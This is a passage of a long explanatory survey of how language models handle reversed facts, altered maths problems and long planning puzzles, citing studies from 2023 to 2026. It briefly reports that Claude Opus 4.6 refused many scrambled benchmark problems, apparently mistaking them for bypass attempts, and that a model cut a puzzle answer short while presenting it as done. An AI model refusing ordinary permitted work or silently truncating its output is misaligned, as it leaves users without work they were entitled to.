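The models' internal activity also led Coda-Forno and colleagues to conclude that the models had stored "A is B" and "B is A" as two separate entries. If a model held a single fact, its activity when it was about to complete "A is B" should resemble its activity on the reversed version more than its activity on unrelated facts. In both models, activity for the two directions was far apart. The group also trained a simple probe to recognise the step from a fact to its reversal. The probe could not distinguish that step from the step to an unrelated fact in Gemma, or from the step to another fact about the same person in BERT.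 They allow that a more complicated link, which a simple probe would miss, could still connect the two entries.

### The effect in newer models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test, covering 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears and checked whether it could continue the text. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. The researchers then asked short questions in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

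All but one of the models did worse on the reversed questions. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of questions about facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the article, and 74 per cent when it did not. With a chain of thought, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. The effect was therefore still present in the leading models of early 2026, but much weaker than the scores of zero reported in 2023. Those zeros came from facts that a model had met in only one order, whereas a fact in Wikipedia has often appeared elsewhere in the reverse order. The newer scores measure how often the problem still occurs, but they leave open whether newer models would reverse a fact they had seen in only one order.

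The disadvantage disappeared when Calderon and colleagues turned the reversed questions into multiple-choice ones. They take this as a sign that the models have the two-way association but fail to recall it. Lin's experiments suggest a simpler explanation. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can go forwards from Oasis to the Boardwalk, so it needs no link in the other direction. A chain of thought may help in a similar way, because a model can write down a few likely bands and check each one in the direction it learned.

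### How people do it

People also recall some things more easily in one direction. Most recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and when they recall a list of words, they are about twice as likely to go from one word to the next on the list as to the previous one. Kahana (2002) reports this in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, a review of decades of memory research. For pairs of ordinary words, though, most experiments found that people recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first.

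Psychologists have also asked whether a pair forms one bond or two links. Kahana tested people on each pair in both directions and found that a person who could recall a pair one way could nearly always recall it the other way, with a correlation close to 1. He took this as evidence for a single bond, the opposite of what Coda-Forno and colleagues found in their models.

One of the exceptions in Kahana's review resembles the way language models learn. In some experiments, people repeatedly had to say the second word of each pair before it appeared. They then recalled it more easily than the first word, apparently because they had practised producing only the second. Next-token training also gives a model practice in only one direction. People develop a moderate bias from such practice, and Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as stark as the one they found in language models.

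People may reverse new associations far more readily than other animals do. Van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, presented people and macaque monkeys with pairs of pictures and sounds in a fixed order for three days, then scanned their brains. When a picture came with the wrong sound, the human brains showed a surprise response in both the learned order and the reverse, while the monkeys' brains showed it only in the learned order. Critics had objected that earlier studies nearly always exposed people to the reversed pairing by accident, for instance by showing both items on the screen together. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, removed those flaws and still found that people reversed what they had learned, which pigeons had failed to do in an earlier version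 of the task.

### What the failure counts against

When the study came out, Marcus called the result a "clear, sharp failure in reasoning" and wrote that a system with this flaw has "no business running all the world's software". The first claim is hard to square with how models handle facts given in context. They easily reverse a sentence that is in the prompt, and Zhu's models worked out that A's son is B from a text that said only that A was B's father. The models failed to recall the fact, which is a separate step from reasoning about it.

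Linguists offer a milder defence of the models. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that natural sentences can seldom be reversed. Saying that a mental illness is the same as a physical illness means something different from saying the reverse, so training on ordinary text gives a model little reason to reverse statements. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also notes that swapping A and B does not always give a valid statement. This is a good reason for a model to give reversed statements less probability, but it doesn't explain Berglund's zero scores. Each of Berglund's descriptions belonged to exactly one person, so such a model would still give the right name a slightly higher probability than a random one.

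Calderon's view that only recall is at fault probably fits many of the Wikipedia facts, since plenty of them appear on the web in both orders. It doesn't fit the invented celebrities, where the researchers found no trace of the reversed fact to recall. The failure counts most clearly against one way of learning facts, storing them in the weights by predicting text from left to right.

This failure matters for the argument that predicting text well requires understanding it. After fine-tuning, GPT-3 could predict "Uriah Hawthorne" from his description almost perfectly, but it had not learned that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer, which any person who knew the fact would know. Hinton could answer that a perfect predictor of all text would need both directions, because people write facts both ways. But such a predictor could learn each direction separately, as BERT and Gemma seem to have done.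 If understanding means correct use in new cases, these models understood the concept of a mother better than they knew who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's child was.

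## Do models still fail when a familiar problem is changed?

GPT-3 could learn a sentence almost perfectly and still fail a question that needed the same fact in reverse. If models only recombine what they have seen, as sceptics argued in 2023, a small change to a familiar problem should also make them fail. Researchers test this with perturbed problems, which are known test problems with changes to their names, numbers, wording or conditions. The results depend heavily on the kind of change and the strength of the model.

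### Four kinds of change

Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Someone could alter the problem in four ways:

- Names and wording: Oliver becomes Priya, the kiwis become plums, and the answer is still 190. A model that now fails was relying on the exact text, perhaps because it had memorised the problem.
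- Numbers: Oliver picks 47 kiwis and then 61. The method stays the same but the answer is now 202. Failure suggests that the model had memorised the old answer, or that it is poor at arithmetic.
- An irrelevant remark: five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is still 190. Failure suggests that the model turns phrases into sums without a clear picture of the situation, or that it misjudged what the questioner wanted.
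- A new condition: on Sunday Oliver picks enough kiwis to double his total so far. The old method gives 190, but the right answer is 204. A model that still says 190 has used a familiar method without checking that it applies.

Giving a familiar problem new conditions tests the sceptics' claim most directly, because a model can't solve the altered problem by following the old solution. But the results are hard to interpret, since the altered problem is often harder for anyone.

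### Rare versions of common tasks

*Reasoning or Reciting?*, a 2023 paper by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, tested language models on 11 familiar tasks with the rules changed. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, because 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. GPT-4 and the other models solved some of the altered problems but did consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions. This is consistent with the models having some general skill that works best on the kinds of problems they have seen most often.

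The same year, *Embers of Autoregression*, by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 does worse on a task when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Decoding takes the same steps in both cases, so GPT-4 must have been relying partly on what text usually looks like.

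The same researchers repeated the tests on o1 in 2024. It did far better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it still did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

### New names and numbers

The best-known study of altered problems is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It is based on GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 primary-school word problems. The researchers turned 100 of these into templates with gaps for names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 ways. They gave the 5,000 new problems to 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

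Many small models did worse on the new versions. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 87.0 to 79.1 per cent. Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names. The strongest models' scores changed little. GPT-4o went from 95.0 to 94.9 per cent, o1-mini rose from 93.0 to 94.5, and o1-preview fell from 96.0 to 92.7.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of their scores on the new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, since GSM8K is public and its problems may have ended up in the training data. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a clearer case in *MATH-Perturb*. They made light changes, mostly to the numbers, to 279 hard competition problems, 164 from the part of a public collection meant for training and 115 from the part reserved for testing. MetaMath, an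 open model with 13 billion weights, solved 32.3 per cent of the originals from the training part but only 7.3 per cent of their altered versions. On the testing part, it solved 5.2 per cent of the originals and 7.8 per cent of the altered versions, so its apparent skill on the training problems was mostly memory.

Light changes to the problems had small and mixed effects on stronger models. GPT-4o's score fell from 67.0 to 62.0 per cent, while o1-mini's rose from 94.3 to 95.0. Huang and colleagues contrasted this with an earlier study of similar changes, in which GPT-4 was the best model and scores lost 58 to 80 per cent of their original value.

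A small drop can also be luck. A model that solves 93 per cent of such problems on average will get at least 96 right in a random set of 100 about one time in six, so o1-preview's fall of 3.3 points is weak evidence of a real decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues did test for luck, but their method treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact. In the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova and two colleagues argued that the test should allow for error in both scores. With that change, the drops are not statistically significant, as Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged. They replied that extensive significance testing would add little to their main argument.

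Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models, allowing for the fact that some templates are harder than others. Only eight models changed significantly. They also found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. They measured the size of the numbers in each problem with

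γ = Σ log₁₀ n

where the sum runs over the whole numbers *n* written as digits. Each extra digit adds about 1, so a problem containing 44 and 58 has a γ of 3.4, and one containing 440 and 580 has a γ of 5.4. Allowing for γ removed half of the remaining significant changes. Five of the eight models also stopped showing a significant change under each of four other prompt formats, two of which asked the model to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

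Chance alone would rarely move 21 of 25 models in the same direction, but slightly harder arithmetic could. The study is therefore weak evidence, even for small models, that new names and numbers make a model's reasoning fail.

### Rewording and scrambled text

Rewording hurt performance more in a test of three small open models. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, altered 677 GSM8K problems. In about half, they replaced the characters' names, and in the rest they wrote numbers in another form, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The table shows how often a model solved the original but failed the altered version.

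| Model | New names | Numbers in another form | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These figures are larger than the net loss, because they leave out problems that a model failed and then solved. Some of the flips could also be chance. If a model solves a given problem with probability *p* on any attempt, it will succeed once and then fail with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 25 per cent. A small change in the prompt can lead to a different solution, much as a second attempt would, even though the models in this test did not choose their words at random. Chance could account for most of the flips after a change of names, but only if the models had about a 50 per cent chance of solving most problems. It can't account for rates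 of 40 to 63 per cent when "$5" becomes "5 dollars".

Han and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. For each model, they took 60 flipped problems and copied the model's internal activity on the original problem into its run on the altered one, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of Llama 3's 60 cases, three of Mistral's and none of Qwen's. Llama 3 could evidently solve most of these problems but processed the new wording badly. They did not test larger models.

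Rewording harms frontier models much less than it harms a small model. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests with typos, stray spaces, padding, additional phrases and paraphrases. For each type of change, they measured the drop from the original score to the score on the worst version, then averaged the drops. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.1, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters lost 11.5. Typos and other damage to single words lowered the two frontier models' scores the most, by 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for GPT-5.

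These drops are probably overestimates, because the worst of several scores is often low partly by luck, and Romanou and colleagues ran each test once. The models also had to reply with just the letter of an answer. When the researchers let Claude write a chain of thought, three of the most harmful changes lowered its score by 2.4 points on average instead of 2.8, so reasoning helped only slightly.

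Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, changed the form of problems much more drastically. They scrambled AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways and told the models how to undo each one. In one version, the text runs from left to right on the first line and from right to left on the next. In another, it runs down the first column and up the second. Accuracy fell by 3 per cent on average for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by up to 54 per cent for the open models. Gemini solved 99 per cent of the 2024 problems with the zigzag lines and 65 per cent with the zigzag columns. A Qwen model with 30 billion weights solved 16 per cent with the lines and about 1 per cent with the columns.

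Much of this measures how well a model handles single letters, which is hard for a system that reads tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, but mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to bypass them. The scrambling also leaves the answer unchanged, so a model that recognises an old AIME problem could answer it from memory. The test is good evidence that the best models can solve problems despite superficial changes, but it does little to rule out contamination.

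### The smaller kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they added an irrelevant remark to a problem. In their version of the kiwi problem, Oliver picks twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights both subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

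On a set of such problems, GPT-4o scored 63.1 per cent, compared with 94.9 per cent on problems from the same templates without the remarks. o1-preview's score fell from 92.7 to 77.4 per cent, and that of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 80.7 to 18.0. Placing eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt helped some models a great deal and others hardly at all. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models tend to turn statements into operations without understanding them, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount.

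A person might also assume that the small kiwis matter, since the problem mentions them. Children make similar mistakes. Around 1980, French researchers asked primary-school pupils how old a ship's captain was if he had 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, and most of them combined the numbers and gave an age. The pupils had apparently learned that a school problem always has an answer and that the answer uses the numbers given. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a grade-school student with real understanding would not vary as the models did when only names changed, but they did not test any students. The other studies of altered problems did not compare the models with people either, so we don't know how much of the models' trouble people would share.

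In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested whether ambiguity explains the drops. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant remarks, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new remark for each of 945 problems. On all 945, the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 sort the remarks and kept only the 117 it judged truly irrelevant. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

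The filter may have removed fair questions along with unfair ones. In one rejected remark, three of a player's baskets had been reclassified from three points to two, which could change the total. But in another, the same bags had held 8 kilograms each last season, which a careful reader would ignore in a question about this season's bags. A model that calls such a remark ambiguous may be making the mistake that the test is meant to detect. A sample of 117 could also miss a drop of a few points. Even so, GPT-4o was the same version that Apple had tested, and it handled remarks such as a 15 per cent discount for orders larger than the one in the question, so it did not turn every discount into a multiplication. Ambiguity probably caused much of its original drop.

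Ambiguity does not excuse all the errors in Apple's study. One problem gives the current prices of Liam's school supplies, mentions that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, and asks what he should pay now. He buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and a ream of paper at $19, so he should pay $291. But o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90.

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, inserted irrelevant sentences into math problems. For example, they added "He runs 60 meters each sprint" to a question about the profit on a renovated house. They took the sentences containing numbers from other GSM8K problems, and added between one sentence and twice as many as the problem already had.

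| Test and model | No added sentences | One | Twice the original number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, o3 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| GSM8K, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion weights | 94.1% | 84.5% | 67.3% |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2, 2 billion | 63.5% | 47.5% | 12.0% |
| AIME 2025, o3 | 88.7% | 87.3% | 80.7% |

Adding a single sentence without numbers barely affected most models, so numbers were what misled them. Qwen2.5-Math and o3 started three points apart on GSM8K but ended 27 points apart, which an ordinary benchmark score would not have predicted.

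This design can also be ambiguous, because a borrowed sentence saying that he spends $20 on lunch would look relevant in a problem about a man's savings. Sun and colleagues also removed the final question from each problem and found that models still gave the expected answer 20 to 40 per cent of the time, which they took as a sign of memory or pattern matching. Memory probably played a part, but a reader could easily guess that a story about buying and repairing a house is meant to lead to a question about profit.

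### When the usual method no longer works

Huang and colleagues also made small edits to problems so that the original method no longer worked. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give presentations, and the task is to find the probability that the three were sitting together. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the first and third presenters were each sitting next to the second. The three must be neighbours, and if they are, there is a one-in-three chance that the middle person presents second, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half of 20 attempts, but it sometimes reduced the new problem to the original and answered 1/12.

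| Model | Original problems | Same method still works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models did much worse when the altered problem needed a new method. Some of that drop is due to difficulty, because Huang and colleagues deliberately made these problems harder as well as different. To estimate how much was due to habit, they read 20 wrong solutions by o1-mini and judged that 40 per cent came from carrying over something from the original problem, such as a method or an assumption. If that share is typical, o1-mini made this kind of mistake on about 9 of every 100 altered problems. The share for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 25 per cent. Stronger models make fewer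 errors of other kinds, so this kind makes up a larger share of their mistakes.

They also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This gave models useful mathematics for some of the altered problems but misled them on others, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. Knowing a method is a separate skill from knowing when it applies, as with the models that could define a rhyme scheme but then failed to follow it.

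*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), a Chinese-language test, used much easier problems. The researchers subtly changed the conditions of elementary reasoning problems and found that leading models could lose more than 50 per cent of their performance. Extra instructions and worked examples did not fix this. The researchers concluded that the models were reciting familiar solutions, but added that this is difficult to correct, because a model that takes every odd condition literally may be too strict about typos. If one word of a famous puzzle has been changed, it is sometimes helpful to assume that the user made a mistake.

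### What the strongest models still lose

The table gives the drop for one of the strongest models in each study.

| Change | Model | Drop | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant remark, ambiguous ones removed | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 to 2 points | *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* |
| Typos, spacing, padding and rewording | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 points | Romanou and colleagues |
| Scrambled text | GPT-5.4 | 3 per cent | Golikov and colleagues |
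| New names and numbers | o1-preview | 3.3 points | Mirzadeh and colleagues |
| Many irrelevant sentences in a hard problem | o3 | 8.0 points | Sun and colleagues |
| A condition that requires a new method | o1-mini | 15.8 points | Huang and colleagues |

The largest drop comes from a model released in 2024. The o3 result covers only the 30 problems of the two 2025 AIME contests, so 8 points is a difference of two or three problems. It is plausible that newer models misapply old methods less often, since irrelevant remarks and scrambled text now lower the best models' scores only slightly. But none of these studies gave a 2026 model problems whose usual method no longer works, and that kind of change matters most for the sceptics' claim.

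### Strong on new mathematics, brittle on old problems

In 2026 some models proved theorems that no mathematician had proved, while in other tests that year models gave wrong answers because of wording such as "5 dollars". Most of the contrast comes from comparing different models. The models that flipped a third of their answers have 7 or 8 billion weights and little reasoning training, and nobody has used them to prove anything new. Contamination can't explain the new proofs, because nobody had published them for a model to memorise.

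Strong models can also misunderstand a question even when they can do the reasoning it requires. Mirzadeh and colleagues made some problems longer by adding conditions that matter to the answer. In one, a hotel phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. They added a lower rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24, and a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10, which brings it to $18. With two added conditions, the score of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights fell from 79.1 to 41.8 per cent, while o1-preview's rose slightly, from 92.7 to 94.0 per cent. Yet adding one irrelevant remark lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points. It could follow the extra steps, but it was poor at deciding which facts the questioner meant it to use. This difficulty seldom arises when a model is asked to prove a theorem, because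 mathematicians state exactly what they assume.

The two kinds of test also count success differently. Every failure counts on a perturbed benchmark, whereas a new proof is a success however many attempts came before it. OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 were an achievement even though the model produced no result for most of the problems it was given. A model could do the same and still get one altered school problem in twenty wrong. The failure rate hardly matters when a computer can check each proof and discard the bad ones, but it matters a great deal to someone who asks the model a single question and can't check the answer.

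## Can models carry out long puzzles and plans step by step?

A fifty-step plan needs all fifty steps to be right. Hinton's riddle about the house needed only one step, repainting the blue rooms, and GPT-4 found it. Researchers who study planning use longer problems and have a program check every action. GPT-4 did badly on those problems in 2023.

### Stacking blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tests models on an old exercise called Blocksworld. The prompts in the group's test collection, *PlanBench* (2022), describe coloured blocks and four actions: pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another, or unstack it. A model may move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. If the goal is to have the orange block on the blue one and a red block is in the way, the plan is to unstack the red block, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack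 it on the blue one.

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 600 block-stacking problems with three to five blocks each. It solved 210, or 35 per cent. When the prompt included a worked example that recorded the blocks' positions after every action, it solved 214. People did much better on similar problems.

The group then renamed the actions and relations without changing the rules. GPT-4 solved one of the 600 problems with misleading names and none with random strings of letters. Renaming makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, which uses only the rules. GPT-4 must have been relying heavily on what it had read about blocks, much as weaker models rely on the usual wording of school mathematics problems. People might also struggle to plan with actions named in random letters, and the human comparison covered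 only the plain version. But in a later test, GPT-4 still solved only 10 per cent when it had the key for translating the new names back.

Valmeekam and colleagues separated two parts of planning, which helps explain why so many users thought GPT-4 could plan. One part is knowing which actions are useful, and a model trained on thousands of wedding plans is good at that. The other is ordering the actions so that none of them interferes with another, and users rarely check a wedding plan for that in advance. Users who point out flaws until the plan works are also doing much of the planning themselves. The group compared this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

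In September 2024 the same group reported a large improvement with an early version of o1 in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). The model solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems, 52.8 per cent of those with misleading names and 37.3 per cent of those with random strings. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6 per cent. It identified only 27 of 100 impossible problems and wrote out a complete plan for 54. A planning program called Fast Downward solved all 600 of the original problems on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each, while the model took 40 seconds and cost 42 cents a problem.

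### Catching up with planning programs

The comparison looked very different a year later. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks of eight kinds, based on an international competition for planning programs. Some involved up to 477 blocks or plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools. A program checked the plans and accepted any valid one, however long. The table includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model that the researchers added in an update. LAMA and Scorpion Maidu are planning programs that search through possible actions, and Scorpion Maidu won a section of the competition in 2023.

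| Solver | Plain names (of 360) | Random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks when the names were random, while Gemini solved 6 per cent fewer. Gemini's drop may be smaller partly because it recognised some of the tasks. Its chains of thought show that, despite the new names, it often identified four of the eight kinds of task, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. But it never recognised the other four kinds, and it still solved 134 of those tasks with random names and 141 with plain ones, which it could not have done by only following familiar wording.

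The planning programs keep some advantages. They ran on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of specialised memory. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the tasks about planetary rovers, while Gemini solved 16. The programs are also still far ahead at finding the shortest plan. Even so, the 2023 finding that language models cannot plan no longer holds for the best models. GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps for running a lift.

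### Apple's four puzzles

A few months before that comparison first appeared, a paper from Apple had persuaded many people that reasoning-trained models did not really reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, came out in June 2025, with some of the researchers who had altered the school mathematics problems. They used four puzzles whose rules stay the same while the size *n* grows:

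- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of *n* discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, one disc at a time and never a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checkers jumping: *n* red and *n* blue pieces in a line swap sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one piece of the other colour, without ever moving backwards. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River crossing: *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
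- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of *n* blocks, as in Kambhampati's tests.

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini, usually 25 times at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning-trained ones, or better, but on medium-sized puzzles the reasoning-trained models were ahead. Beyond a certain size every model scored zero or close to it. On the Tower of Hanoi the reasoning-trained models began to fail at seven or eight discs. Their chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, then got shorter near the size at which they failed, although they were well below their token limits.

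Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with checkers jumping. Failures were also erratic. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, yet failed a river crossing that takes 11, typically around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few larger river crossings because these are rare on the web.

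Newspapers including The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the paper, and critics took it as proof that language models were stochastic parrots.

### What the replies got right

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. He made three main objections, some stronger than others.

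His objection about the river crossings is right. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so Apple had marked models as failing impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases, but noted that their models had already failed at three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model easily solved puzzles with a boat for two, the boat size with which Apple's models had failed. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and part of Apple's result was specific to the models it used.

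Lawsen also argued that the answers were too long for the models to write. He estimated about ten tokens per move, and the models could write at most 64,000 to 100,000 tokens. A tower of 13 discs needs 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, which is more than some of the models could write. Apple removed the towers above 12 discs. But most models had already failed by nine discs, and eight discs need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the models failed before reaching their limits, and suggested that they chose to stop early. One had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

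Stopping early could explain some incomplete answers, but not wrong moves. With ten discs, the first illegal move typically came within the first 100 or so of the 1,023. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini to solve the tower in short stages, each a separate request starting from the current position, and it still failed at around eight discs. In another repeat, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), the length limit never cut off a model's answer. The limit therefore explains the failures on the very largest towers but few of the others.

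The third objection was that the models knew the solution. Lawsen asked several of them for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, and nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are common in training data, and compared the request to letting a student use software in an integration exam. They have a point, since reproducing a well-known program takes little reasoning, but Lawsen's result still shows that the models knew the method and had trouble carrying it out.

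It also makes the failure to benefit from the algorithm less surprising, because reminding a model of a method it knows adds very little. The checkers result has a different weakness. The algorithm Apple supplied for that puzzle tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so a model following it in writing would have had more work to do and more chances to make a mistake. Apple's surviving finding is narrower than its paper's title suggests. The reasoning-trained models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a simple procedure for a few hundred steps. The replies do not explain why the errors came so early, or why models sometimes went wrong sooner with twelve discs than with ten.

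### How small errors add up

Part of the explanation may be LeCun's arithmetic of 2023, with moves in place of tokens. If a solver gets each move right with probability *p*, the chance of finishing a tower of *n* discs without a mistake is

P = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. A solver that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time will finish without a mistake about 36 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰²³). At 99.99 per cent, it will do so about 90 per cent of the time.

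| Discs | Moves | 99% of moves right | 99.9% right | 99.99% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a solver with a fixed, fairly low error rate per move will go from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing as a few discs are added. Its scores would look like a sudden collapse of reasoning, even though its accuracy on each move had not changed.

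This calculation doesn't fit Apple's results exactly. A first error around move 100 suggests that Claude got about 99 per cent of moves right, but then it should have failed the five-disc tower a quarter of the time. It hardly ever did, so its error rate must have been higher on the larger towers. Shojaee and colleagues also checked whether the failures came from the models picking tokens partly at random. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, it failed at eight discs, slightly earlier than before.

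Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a better description. They asked three reasoning-trained models for the first moves of a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi. They labelled the discs randomly to rule out memorised solutions and supplied a simple rule for every move. Accuracy still fell to near zero as the number of moves grew. They also tested seven other repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list and adding long numbers, with about 200,000 prompts in all. A formula that treats errors as independent fitted the results poorly. A second formula fitted most of the tasks well. It assumes that small inaccuracies in the model's attention to earlier tokens build up until they cause a wrong choice. Each later step is then riskier as the text gets longer, so accuracy stays near 100 per cent for a while and then drops. This formula failed completely for one model on ordinary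 addition, perhaps because the model switched between methods. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi comes from an accumulation of small errors, since their rule left nothing to reason about.

### Checking and retrying

Both calculations assume that nobody catches mistakes. Suppose a checker tests each move and makes the solver try again whenever it finds an error. If it catches half the errors of a solver that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of finishing ten discs rises from 36 to 60 per cent. If it catches nine in ten, the error rate falls to about one in 10,000 moves and the chance rises to 90 per cent, the same as if the solver itself made a tenth as many errors.

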